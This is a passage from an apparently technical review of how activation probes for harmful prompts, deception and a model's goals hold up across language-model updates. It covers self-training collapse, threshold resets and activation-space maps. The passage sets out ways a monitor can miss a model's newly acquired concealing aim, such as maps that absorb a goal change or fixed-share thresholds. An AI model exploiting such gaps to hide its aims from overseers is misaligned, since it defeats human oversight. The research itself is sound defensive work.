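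This is collapse, in which the classifier stops predicting a class that still occurs. In the worked example, the opposite happened and false alarms multiplied. Collapse would be more dangerous for a goal probe, because many false alarms would at least make someone investigate, while a probe that has stopped flagging anything gives the same readings as a good probe on a harmless model.

Real image classifiers collapse too, sometimes after a long period of good results. Hoang and colleagues ran several adaptation methods through the same sequence of corrupted images 20 times. RoTTA's error rate started at 24.6%, well below the 43.5% of a classifier that never adapted, but reached 70.3% by the last pass. On a harder dataset, TRIBE's error rate rose from 63.6% to 79.8% over ten passes, then reached 96.5% two passes later.

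Newer methods have not removed the problem. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested a range of them on a long stream of images with slowly changing corruptions. At the hardest setting, the classifier that never adapted got 1.27% right. PALM, a 2025 method, got 0.13%, about what guessing gives with a thousand classes. An older method got 12.48%. Adding COME, also from 2025, reduced that to 0.12%, while adding ReservoirTTA, from the same year, raised it to 13.71%.

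*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) provides some contrary evidence, reporting no collapse in any of three methods over a stream of 256 batches. One method improved from 74.37% to 76.37% when the same kind of noise returned. But 256 batches is short. One of Hoang and colleagues' tests lasted 80,000 batches, and on their harder dataset RoTTA improved for the first three passes before collapsing.

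Brain decoders can also gain from self-training without a corrector, at least for a while. Duan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptation via Dual-Stage Alignment and Self-Supervision for Fast-Calibration Brain-Computer Interfaces*, adapted decoders of scalp recordings to new people by updating each decoder on its own soft labels after every trial. Average accuracy rose by 4.9% on one type of task and 3.6% on another. Self-training may account for only part of the gain, because their method also realigns the incoming signals, which needs no labels. Adapting once to a new person also takes much less time than following a language model through months of training.

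### Filters, class shares, old labels and resets

Refitting only on the labels that the probe is most sure of works well until the probe needs recalibrating, which is when the engineer wants to do it. In the worked example, about 79% of items that score above 3 are truly bad, compared with 16% of all flagged items, so a filter at 3 would help a lot if a score of 3 still meant what it used to. If an update raises every score by 1.5, many harmless items also pass the filter, and only about 12% of the items that pass are truly bad. Kumar and colleagues dropped the least confident 10% of images at each step and got similar results when they kept them.

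Another approach is to fix the share of items in each class. Arazo and colleagues penalised their network for departing from equal shares, which they knew to be correct for their images. In the worked example, the engineer could keep flagging the top 5.9% of scores, as the original threshold did. The threshold would then stay at 1.645 however often the engineer refitted it. If an update raised every score equally, the threshold would rise by the same amount, so this method easily and fully corrects that kind of drift.

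But flagging a fixed share of items fails when the model's goals change. Suppose an update makes 10% of items bad instead of 1%. The top 5.9% can't include them all, so the threshold rises to about 2.84 and the probe catches 57% of bad items, while the old threshold would still have caught 91%. Keeping the share fixed corrects for a real increase in bad aims as if it were an error in the probe.

Old labels can anchor the retraining. CORP mixed in recordings from earlier days, and Arazo and colleagues put true labels in every batch. Hoang and colleagues had no labels, so they penalised the adapting classifier for disagreeing with the original one on the same images. This penalty alone reduced the average error on the first dataset from 42.6% to 25.4%, while penalising changes to the weights hardly helped. If a model's goals have changed, an anchor ties the goal probe to its old goals, as any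 refit on old labels would.

Resetting the classifier is the bluntest remedy. Some methods return it to its original state at fixed intervals, which erases what it has learned along with its errors. Lim and colleagues reset only the layers nearest the output, where the damage starts, and only when predictions become more concentrated in a few classes than their recent average. Their method classified 22.21% of examples correctly in their hardest setting, compared with 15.41% for fixed resets.

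They point out that without labels nobody can tell whether predictions are skewed because the classifier has collapsed or because the data are skewed. For images, an unnecessary reset does little harm and even helped in one of their tests. Resetting a goal probe is much riskier, because if flags jump from 1% to 20% of items, a reset discards what may be the first sign that the model has changed.

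Resets also suit image classifiers better than probes, because the original classifier remains a reasonable place to start again once its own updates are undone. A language model in training keeps moving away from the checkpoint on which engineers fitted the original probe, so that probe gets worse with every update to the model. Repeating the chain of refits from the beginning would reproduce the same mistakes.

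### What could take the language model's place

A corrector for a goal probe would need information about the model's aims that the probe can't extract from the activations. Its errors would also have to differ from the probe's, and it would have to stay valid after the update.

CORP benefits from the way letters constrain each other within a word. Goals may have similar structure, because an aim usually lasts for many steps of a task. If a probe flags concealment at steps 1 to 10 and 12 to 20 of a job but not at step 11, the reading at step 11 is probably wrong, and an engineer can relabel it. PRI-T used the same assumption to infer cursor targets. Relabeling in this way would remove scattered errors but not systematic ones. For example, a probe that has come to track evasive wording will make the same mistake at every step of an evasively worded job.

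Another language model could read the transcript and judge the first model's aims. It would add outside knowledge, but it would mostly see behaviour, which may not reveal a hidden aim. A judge that relied on what is usual would be worse. CORP's language model is useful because most sentences are ordinary, so an improbable output is usually an error. But a bad aim is also improbable, so a judge that worked the same way would tend to change "this model is concealing something" to "this model is doing its job". The refit would then train the probe on the wrong label, as could happen in CORP if the language model replaced an unusual surname with a more common word.

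No published study seems to have retrained a goal or deception probe on its own output from checkpoint to checkpoint. The probes described so far got their labels from outside. The case against self-training them therefore rests on theory and on results from image classifiers, which are suggestive but indirect. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a probe for an agent's assigned task, hide the labels, self-train it across a series of checkpoints and then compare its output with the tasks in the prompts. They would need to make one task rare and change how rare it is partway through, because keeping the tasks' shares equal and constant would leave out the conditions most likely to break the method.

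## Frozen safety probes across sixteen public model updates

A developer who doesn't trust a probe to retrain itself can keep using it unchanged when the model changes. Shire and Kim tested this approach with a probe that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so the labels stay correct after an update and the probe's errors are easy to count.

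### Eighteen tests with a fixed threshold

For each test, Shire and Kim fitted linear probes to the older model on 3,200 labelled prompts and chose the layer that gave the best ranking. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reached it. Then they swapped in the newer model, kept the probe and threshold, and compared error rates on prompts they had not used for fitting.

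Shire and Kim used sixteen updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, which makes 18 cells, nine in each of two phases. Most cells in the first phase go from a base model, which only continues text, to the version that its developer trained to follow instructions. Nearly all cells in the second phase start from a model that already follows instructions. Some of these updates are new releases, and others are single steps in a model's training. Shire and Kim chose the second phase's updates by a rule they had fixed before seeing any of that phase's scores, but they had no such rule for the first.

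In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells. In the second, it at least doubled in two cells and fell by more than half in one. The first phase fed every model raw text, while the second mostly used each model's chat format. Shire and Kim say they can't tell whether this change in format explains the different results or whether instruction-following models are safer to update.

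| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → supervised | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
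| OLMo-2-7B, supervised → preference-tuned | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference-tuned → final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The worst cell is the first row, where the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 differs from 15.12/1.01 because it is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) At 100,000 harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 15,000. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed more.

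The last row is more worrying. False alarms nearly stopped, which an operator might welcome, but the probe also caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. No other cell failed in this direction, so this result is little evidence of how common such failures are.

### How the scores move

A uniform shift in normally distributed scores explains most of the first row. Suppose harmless prompts have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that 1% of them reach a threshold of 2.33. If the update raises every score by 1.29, the threshold is only 1.04 above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts reach it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the AUROC doesn't change.

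The same model predicts the extra detections fairly well. The old probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts, which puts their mean score at 2.06 if their spread is also 1. Raising that mean by 1.29 should let the probe catch about 85%, and it actually caught 79.1%. So the scores did not all shift by the same amount, and Shire and Kim found this more generally. In the second phase, they tried to account for the changed false-positive rates at seven layers per update, or 63 cases. Using only the change in the average harmless score, they came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 73% of cases. Also using the change in spread raised this to 90.5%.

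The new false alarms are concentrated in some kinds of prompt. The XSTest prompt set includes 250 safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" At one layer of the worst pair, the probe went from flagging 5.3% of these prompts to flagging 48.0%.

The effect of an update also depends on its training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on a dataset of safety preferences. The threshold's error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large after the safety training. Twenty-five training steps were enough to cause this increase, and longer training did not add to it. Shire and Kim suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but they trained only once on each dataset.

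### When the ranking suffers too

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, gives a more pessimistic account of fine-tuning. Duan fitted probes on two instruction-following models to detect four properties: whether a prompt is harmful, whether the stakes are high, whether the text contains personal information, and whether the model ought to refuse. The updates were either quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, or fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the weights.

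Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Quantization caused a big drop in 1.9% of cases, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning in 43.3%, and LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model in 53.8%. After fine-tuning of any kind, 13.75% of probes had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Probes for personal information had big drops most often, in 57.1% of cases across all the updates, compared with 7.9% for the refusal probes.

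By these criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells is stale, including the one with fifteen times as many false alarms. Part of the disagreement arises because AUROC ignores the threshold, but that can't explain why AUROC itself fell so much further in Duan's experiments. The median change after LoRA was −0.037 for Duan and about −0.009 in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs. Shire and Kim don't explain the difference.

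Some obvious explanations account for little of the difference between the two studies. Duan included layers poorly suited to probing, but Shire and Kim also tried many layers in their first phase, and only 2 of 156 combinations of cell and layer met Duan's criteria. The personal-information probes raise Duan's average, especially because some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove such information. But the harmfulness probes, which most closely match Shire and Kim's, had big drops in 35.9% of cases.

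The token that the probe reads seems a better candidate. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged the activations over many tokens, which may smooth out some of the changes. When Shire and Kim tried the last position in their second phase, the AUROC change for OLMo-2's supervised step reached −0.048, just short of a big drop. But they also chose new layers and settings for the probe in that check, so the result is only suggestive. Duan also trained the probes on fewer than 600 prompts, and a probe fitted to little data may depend more on accidental features of the old model.

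For most of Duan's stale probes, the updated model's activations still contained the relevant information. Retraining with labels recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones restored the probes without labels, although in Shire and Kim's tests such maps did not reliably restore the false-positive rate.

### Which training stage does the damage

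Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. They first train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to prefer the better of two answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The OLMo models are useful here because their developer publishes a checkpoint after each stage.

Most of the change seems to come at the supervised stage. For OLMo-2, that stage multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, although the input also changed to a chat format, and the two later stages hardly changed the rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a probe at each stage to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. The probe's direction barely changed after the supervised stage, with a cosine of at least 0.998 between any two later directions. In the 7B model, the base direction had a cosine of only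 0.72 with the later ones, an angle of about 44°. Shire and Kim describe two anonymous submissions with similar results. *Fighting the Drift* applied frozen probes across the stages of two models and found that most of their shortfall against refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage. *The Base Case* found that rankings were preserved while thresholds drifted, though they drifted less when the starting model had already been through post-training.

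A probe can still work after the underlying direction has turned. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted harmful-prompt probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027.

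If the line between the two classes rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a linear probe keeps cos θ of the distance between them, which is still 82% at 35°. In the imitating models, where the angles were largest, the probes kept 88% to 98% of that distance. However, they also flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so a steady AUROC partly reflects the probes consistently detecting alarming language.

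Reinforcement learning can also make a probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a version of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning on code, without a supervised stage first. Their prompts paired names with tasks, and the probe read which task belonged to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half the loss. This is one training run, and the missing supervised stage may be why reinforcement learning affected the probe so much. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had hardly changed from the base model's.

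Refitting a probe works well when trusted labels are available. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes for true and false statements on each stage of OLMo-3 and found lower error after post-training than in the base model, regardless of the number of labels. None of the results above suggest that safety information becomes harder to read as training goes on.

### Re-setting the threshold

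Shire and Kim's cheapest repair leaves the probe's weights alone and changes only the threshold.

1. Keep the harmless prompts that set the original threshold. Shire and Kim used 1,000.
2. After the update, run them through the new model and score them with the old probe.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that at most 1% of them (ten prompts) reach.

The repair needs no new labels because a harmless request stays harmless when the model changes. Across the nine first-phase cells, the repair brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

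The repair doesn't guarantee that the probe catches as many harmful prompts as before. In the worst cell, the probe caught 35.1% of them after the repair, compared with 39.6% before the update. On the second dataset, the same update reduced detection from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other cells, detection stayed about the same or improved.

A developer can't detect such a loss by scoring only harmless prompts. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, harmful prompts had a mean score of 2.06. If an update halved that mean to 1.03 without changing the harmless scores, resetting the threshold would leave it at 2.33 and the false-positive rate at exactly 1%, but detection would fall from about 40% to 10%. The developer could notice the drop by also scoring labelled harmful prompts, which is easy for this kind of probe if they have kept some. Those prompts can't show how many harmful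 prompts of a new kind the probe misses, though.

The reference prompts must also resemble the ones that set the original threshold. *The Base Case* found that harmless prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Using unlabelled live traffic is riskier. Shire and Kim tried keeping the flagged share of traffic constant, which worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the probe caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of harmful prompts on the main dataset. At 25%, it caught 5% or less. The repair depends on trusted reference prompts and an honest supplier of the update.

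### Probes in production

Shire and Kim assume that an operator leaves the probe and threshold unchanged when a new model arrives, but they don't claim that any company does this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* comes from a team whose work informed probes that Google has deployed against misuse. The team chose thresholds that minimised a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms on validation data, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. It tested only changes to the inputs, such as longer prompts, conversations with several turns, and attempts to get around the safeguards. Training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much as training on shorter ones, so repeating it for every release would be expensive.

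The Gemini team also tested a two-threshold system, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to a larger language model. This would probably reduce the effect of an upward shift in scores, because the larger model would receive some of the new false alarms and could clear them. It would help less with a downward shift, because harmful prompts that fell below the lower threshold would never reach the larger model.

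Routine recalibration exists for other classifiers. Shire and Kim cite *Full-Range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), which describes a method for recalibrating a security detector at every release. The method uses harmless examples to correct the false-positive rate at every threshold, so that the rate an operator chooses stays accurate from one version to the next.

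### When the harmless examples are uncertain

A goal probe's harmless examples are those on which the model has no bad aim, and training can change which examples qualify. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo 3 on the same requests at different training stages. On one benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, and the supervised version that became the Instruct model gave unsafe answers to 3.0%, so at least 36% of the requests went from an unsafe answer to a safe one. The next stage, preference training, raised the unsafe rate again. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a similar pattern in the Instruct model's expressed values. Safety-related values rose in the supervised stage and fell in preference training. Answers and expressed values are not the same as aims, but these changes make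 it hard to assume that aims stay fixed.

Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 reference tasks on which the old model had no bad aim, and an update gives the model a bad aim on 50 of them. The reset threshold allows at most ten flags among the 1,000 tasks. Even if the probe scores all 50 above the other 950, it misses at least 40 of them. The developer, who still assumes the model has no bad aim on any of the tasks, measures a false-positive rate of 1%.

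A developer could restrict the reference set to tasks that leave little room for a bad aim, such as sorting a list of numbers. The labels would be more reliable, but the threshold would be based on different tasks from the ones that matter. An agent with access to passwords or to its own test results might produce quite different scores even with no bad aim, just as XSTest's safe prompts do because they contain alarming words.

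Scoring the stored tasks again after an update still takes little effort and is worthwhile, because a jump in the flagged share from 1% to 15% shows that something has changed. With Shire and Kim's probe, the developer knows that the extra flags are errors and can safely raise the threshold. With a goal probe, the developer would first have to examine the flagged tasks and find other evidence of what the model was trying to do.

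## Aligning activation spaces to carry a probe to a new model

Resetting a probe's threshold can't fix it if the direction it should measure has changed in the new model. Another approach leaves the probe unchanged and translates the new model's activations into a form the probe can use. The translation needs no labels, only texts that developers can run through both models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used this approach to transfer probes even between models from different companies.

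### Describing an example by its angles to others

Separately trained models have no coordinates in common. The 500th activation in one model has nothing to do with the 500th in another, and the lists may have different lengths. Bakker and Louizos therefore describe each example by its relation to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. If h(x) is the list of activations for example x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the description is

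r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ))]

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

Here s is the angle between two lists treated as vectors. The probe takes the k angles as its input instead of the activations.

Suppose x has the activations (1, 0) and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 2). The angles between x and the anchors are 45° and 90°. A second model rotates all three vectors by 90° and doubles their length, which puts x at (0, 2) and the anchors at (−2, 2) and (−4, 0). The angles are unchanged, so the probe gives the same score. They would change if the second model added a constant to every coordinate or stretched some coordinates more than others. The method therefore relies on the two models arranging examples in roughly the same way.

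The single-layer version calculates the angles from one layer, so someone has to decide which layer of the new model corresponds to it. The whole-network version joins the activations from all the layers into one long list before calculating the angles. This gives one angle per anchor however many layers the model has, so nobody has to match layers. The activations are not rescaled before joining, so layers with larger activations affect the angles more.

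A developer carries a probe over by fitting it to the old model's angles using labels, running the anchors through the new model once, and applying the probe to the new model's angles.

### How well anchored probes travel

For most of their tests, Bakker and Louizos used six instruction-following models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted which answer to a trivia question was correct, which answer the model was about to choose, and whether another model (Llama Guard) would label the model's response unsafe. On four models, some of them not among the six, the probes also predicted whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct, based on its first 128 tokens. They used 300 anchors for trivia and maths and 600 for safety.

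| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

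The figures are AUROCs for the whole-network version, with two answer options per trivia question. For the last column, the researchers chose which model's probe to carry over by testing the candidates on the other models they had labels for.

On average, the carried probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance. For maths, they kept (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5) = 88%. The averages were 85.0% for safety, 90.7% for correct trivia answers and 99.1% for the answer the model was about to choose. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary safety probes between a Llama and a Mistral model with the same number of layers and activations, the average AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

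The averages hide some complete failures. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725 when averaged over all possible source models, keeping only 58% of its margin above chance. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, where every carried probe scored near chance although a probe fitted on the model itself worked well. The maths probes also failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUROC of 0.524 compared with 0.787 for a probe fitted on that model. A carried probe can therefore pick up something other than the intended information even when that information is readable in the new model.

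A safety probe moved from Mistral to Llama did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.429, while one moved from Llama to Mistral reached 0.829. Choosing the source model carefully would help here, because Mistral's probe also did badly on most of the other models. But it didn't help with GPT-OSS, where the researchers had already chosen the source this way. Without labels from the new model, a developer can't directly tell whether choosing carefully has helped.

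Good transfer could save a lot of labelling. A probe for multiple-choice answers, fitted on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 0.948 when transferred to a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for a probe fitted directly on the larger model. But transfer in the opposite direction gave results near chance.

The relevant test for recalibration is an update to a single model. Bakker and Louizos trained two Qwen models to refuse unsafe requests and tested probes for unsafe prompts before and after the training. Ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC (out of 100), and whole-network anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2. The anchors may not explain all of this difference, because the ordinary probes each used one layer while the anchored ones combined six. On the larger model, single-layer anchored probes mostly lost more than ordinary ones, up to 13 points.

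These probes also compared the updated model's activations with the anchors' activations in the old model. Running the anchors through the updated model, as a developer must do when moving to an unrelated model, did not reliably reduce the loss and sometimes increased it.

### Fitting a map between two checkpoints

When both models have the same number of activations, a developer can instead fit a map from the new activations to the old ones. The developer runs n prompts through both checkpoints and puts the new activations in a table X and the old ones in a table Y, with one row per prompt in the same order. The developer then subtracts the average row from each table, m′ for X and m for Y.

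Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the best map Q that only rotates or reflects, so that it preserves every length and angle. It minimises the squared distance between the mapped new activations and the old ones:

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖XQ‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

(The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) Because Q preserves lengths, ‖XQ‖² equals ‖X‖² whatever Q is, and only the last term matters. Let M = XᵀY, and write its singular value decomposition as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σᵢ ≥ 0. Then

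tr(QᵀM) = tr(ΣVᵀQᵀU) = Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, with Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives

Q = UVᵀ

Ridge regression allows any linear map B, including ones that stretch, and adds a penalty λ on large entries:

B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The penalty is necessary because a model may have 4,096 activations per layer while the developer has only 1,000 prompts. Without it, the map could fit those prompts perfectly and be useless on others. Procrustes has a related problem, since 1,000 prompts don't determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions. Of the orthogonal maps that fit equally well, Shire and Kim chose the one closest to the identity.

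For a linear probe, the developer can build the map into the weights and run the monitor at no extra cost. With Procrustes, the carried probe is

w′ = Qw and b′ = b + w·m − w′·m′

and with ridge, B takes the place of Q. Writing out the ridge version shows what it does:

w′ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(Yw)

Yw lists the old probe's scores on the old model's activations, with the mean score subtracted. Carrying a probe through a ridge map is therefore the same as fitting a new probe by ridge regression with those scores as the labels.

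### What the fitted maps repaired

Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts that were not in the test, and used it for all four kinds of probe. Of 216 cases, 105 did not need repair. The maps repaired the other 111, which included 51 of the 54 cases with personal-information probes.

Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. The second condition is lenient, because a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. Typical results were much better than that, with personal-information probes returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations both made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt's new activations with its old ones. The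 description gives the map's form but doesn't make clear how Duan fitted it.

Shire and Kim fitted ridge and Procrustes maps on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, then checked the false-positive rate as well as the ranking. AUROC was acceptable in every case, but it had also been acceptable without a map. They counted the false-positive rate as off target if it differed from the target by more than a factor of 1.5.

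| Updates | Off target with ridge | Off target with Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, mostly base to instruct | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase, mostly between instruct models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Ridge's penalty shrinks the mapped activations towards their average, which is one plausible reason for its results. If harmless scores are normally distributed and the map shrinks their spread by 10%, a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless prompts flags only about 0.5%, while the AUROC stays the same. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because the mean and spread of the mapped scores accounted for the false-positive rate in every Procrustes case but in only 56% and 63% of ridge cases in the two phases of public updates. Re-setting the threshold would fix the rate in any of these cases and is easier than fitting a map.

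Alignment also has mixed results across longer stretches of training. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the Drift* found that alignment closed much of the gap between a frozen probe and a refitted one, but the aligned probe's performance could level off below the refitted probe's or even fall below the frozen probe's.

### Brain implants without paired recordings

Engineers working on brain implants have also used alignment, but under harder conditions, because they can't record the same brain activity on two different days the way a developer can run the same prompt through two checkpoints.

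Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain–computer interface*, paired the electrodes instead. They summarised each day's recordings as a small number of shared patterns, which gives each electrode a short list of weights on those patterns. They used Procrustes on the electrodes with the most stable weights to align the new patterns with the old ones, then applied the old decoder to the result. Monkeys regained good control of a cursor after severe and abrupt changes in the recordings. The method worked without knowing where the monkey was trying to go, and it could do better than recalibration with known targets.

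NoMAD, which Karpowicz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*, uses no pairs. It learns how activity in the motor cortex normally unfolds over time, then adjusts the translation of later recordings until the distribution of activity matches that of the first day. On recordings from monkeys, decoding stayed accurate for weeks to months without new labels. But PRI-T did better than an alignment method during T5's month of live use, so alignment isn't always the best choice for implants.

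Matching distributions assumes that the user keeps doing roughly the same mix of things. Experimenters can easily arrange this in a cursor task because they choose the targets, but an update could change how often a model has each aim. Suppose a goal coordinate is +1 when the model aims to conceal something and −1 when it doesn't, and an update raises the share of concealment from 10% to 90%. Flipping the sign of the coordinate makes the new distribution match the old one perfectly. A method that matches distributions could therefore flip the sign, and the probe would then indicate concealment only on the 10% of prompts where the model is open.

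### When the map absorbs a change of goal

Pairing the prompts doesn't remove the problem. For example, a model might have two activations, where the first reflects the topic and the second is the goal coordinate just described. The probe has w = (0, 1), b = 0 and a threshold of 0, so it flags a prompt when the second activation is positive. An update then reverses the model's aim on all four prompts that the developer uses to fit the map.

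| Prompt | Old activations | New activations | New aim | Unchanged probe | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | Open | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | Open | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | Conceal | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Conceal | 1 | −1 |

All the averages are zero. Multiplying out the table gives M = XᵀY with 20 and −4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so Q keeps the first activation and flips the sign of the second. The carried probe therefore has w′ = (0, −1). It reproduces the old scores exactly but is wrong about the new model on every prompt, while the unchanged probe is right.

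The map fits perfectly despite the error, so a good fit doesn't show that the map is correct. Duan's controls wouldn't catch the error either, because random rotations and mismatched pairs would still fit worse than the true pairs. Forbidding reflections would help with two activations, but with thousands the map could also flip an unimportant coordinate, which would make it a rotation.

The table of activations would be identical if the update had only changed the coordinates and the later layers had adjusted to match. In that case, the model would still conceal on prompts 1 and 2, and the carried probe would be right. The developer therefore can't tell which probe to use from the activations on these prompts. Anchored probes have the same weakness if the developer runs the anchors through the updated model, because flipping a coordinate everywhere leaves all the angles unchanged. Keeping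 the anchors' old activations would reveal the reversal, but a harmless change of coordinates would also show up as a change.

A complete reversal is an extreme case. A more likely one is that the model acquires the same new aim on every prompt in the fitting set, so the goal coordinate goes from −1 to +1 on each. Subtracting the averages is then enough to hide the change. With w′ = w, the formula for the constant gives b′ = 0 + (−1) − (+1) = −2, so the new activation of +1 scores −1, the same as before.

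Changes on a minority of prompts do much less harm. Suppose there are 100 prompts, half at +1 and half at −1, whose goal coordinate is unrelated to the other activations. If an update reverses five of them, split about evenly between the halves, the goal entry of M is about 95 − 5 = 90. Procrustes keeps the sign, and the carried probe gives the correct reading on all 100 prompts, including the five that changed. If the update reverses 60, the entry is 40 − 60 = −20, the sign flips, and all 100 readings are wrong. Ridge changes more gradually. With a negligible penalty, it multiplies the goal coordinate by 0.9 after five reversals and by 0.6 after 20, so after 20 a probe with a threshold of 0.7 flags nothing.

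Bakker and Louizos's probes for the answer a model was about to choose had an AUROC of at least 0.983 after being carried to a new model. This included TruthfulQA, where the models averaged only 69% correct and presumably often disagreed. So a carried probe can predict the new model's choice even where it differs from the old model's. But which option a model will pick is closely tied to its next token, and nothing suggests that the models' choices were reversed as a group.

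Shire and Kim found something similar when they tried to corrupt the maps by adding harmful prompts, up to 1%, to the fitting set. This doubled or halved the false-positive rate in only 5 of 162 cases. A fitted map roughly averages over its prompts, so a few odd ones have little effect on it, but averaging gives no protection against a change that most of the prompts share.

### Fitting on inputs where the goal cannot have changed

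An obvious remedy is to fit the map on goal-neutral inputs, those on which the update can't have changed the model's aim, but these are hard to identify. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the stances that models express during post-training, and gives an example where the base model answers a question about immigration neutrally and the final model answers in favour. A developer who fitted the map on that question, assuming that nothing had changed, would have been wrong about the expressed stance and possibly about the aim. Sums, sorting tasks and geography questions seem safer.

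Those inputs have a different defect, which is that the less they involve the goal, the less they can show where the goal direction went. In the example with two activations, a truly neutral prompt might have a goal coordinate of 0 in both models. The goal entry of M is then also 0, so keeping the coordinate's sign and flipping it fit equally well. Shire and Kim's rule of staying close to the identity would keep the sign, which assumes that the goal direction hasn't moved. Ridge would set the coordinate to 0 and give every prompt the same score. Real activations are less tidy than this example, and neutral prompts may still reveal a good deal about how nearby directions have turned.

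How well the anchors cover the new data seems to matter in practice. When Bakker and Louizos carried a safety probe to a new model and a new dataset at once, the AUROC was 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but only 0.651 in the other direction, where the new examples lay further from the anchors.

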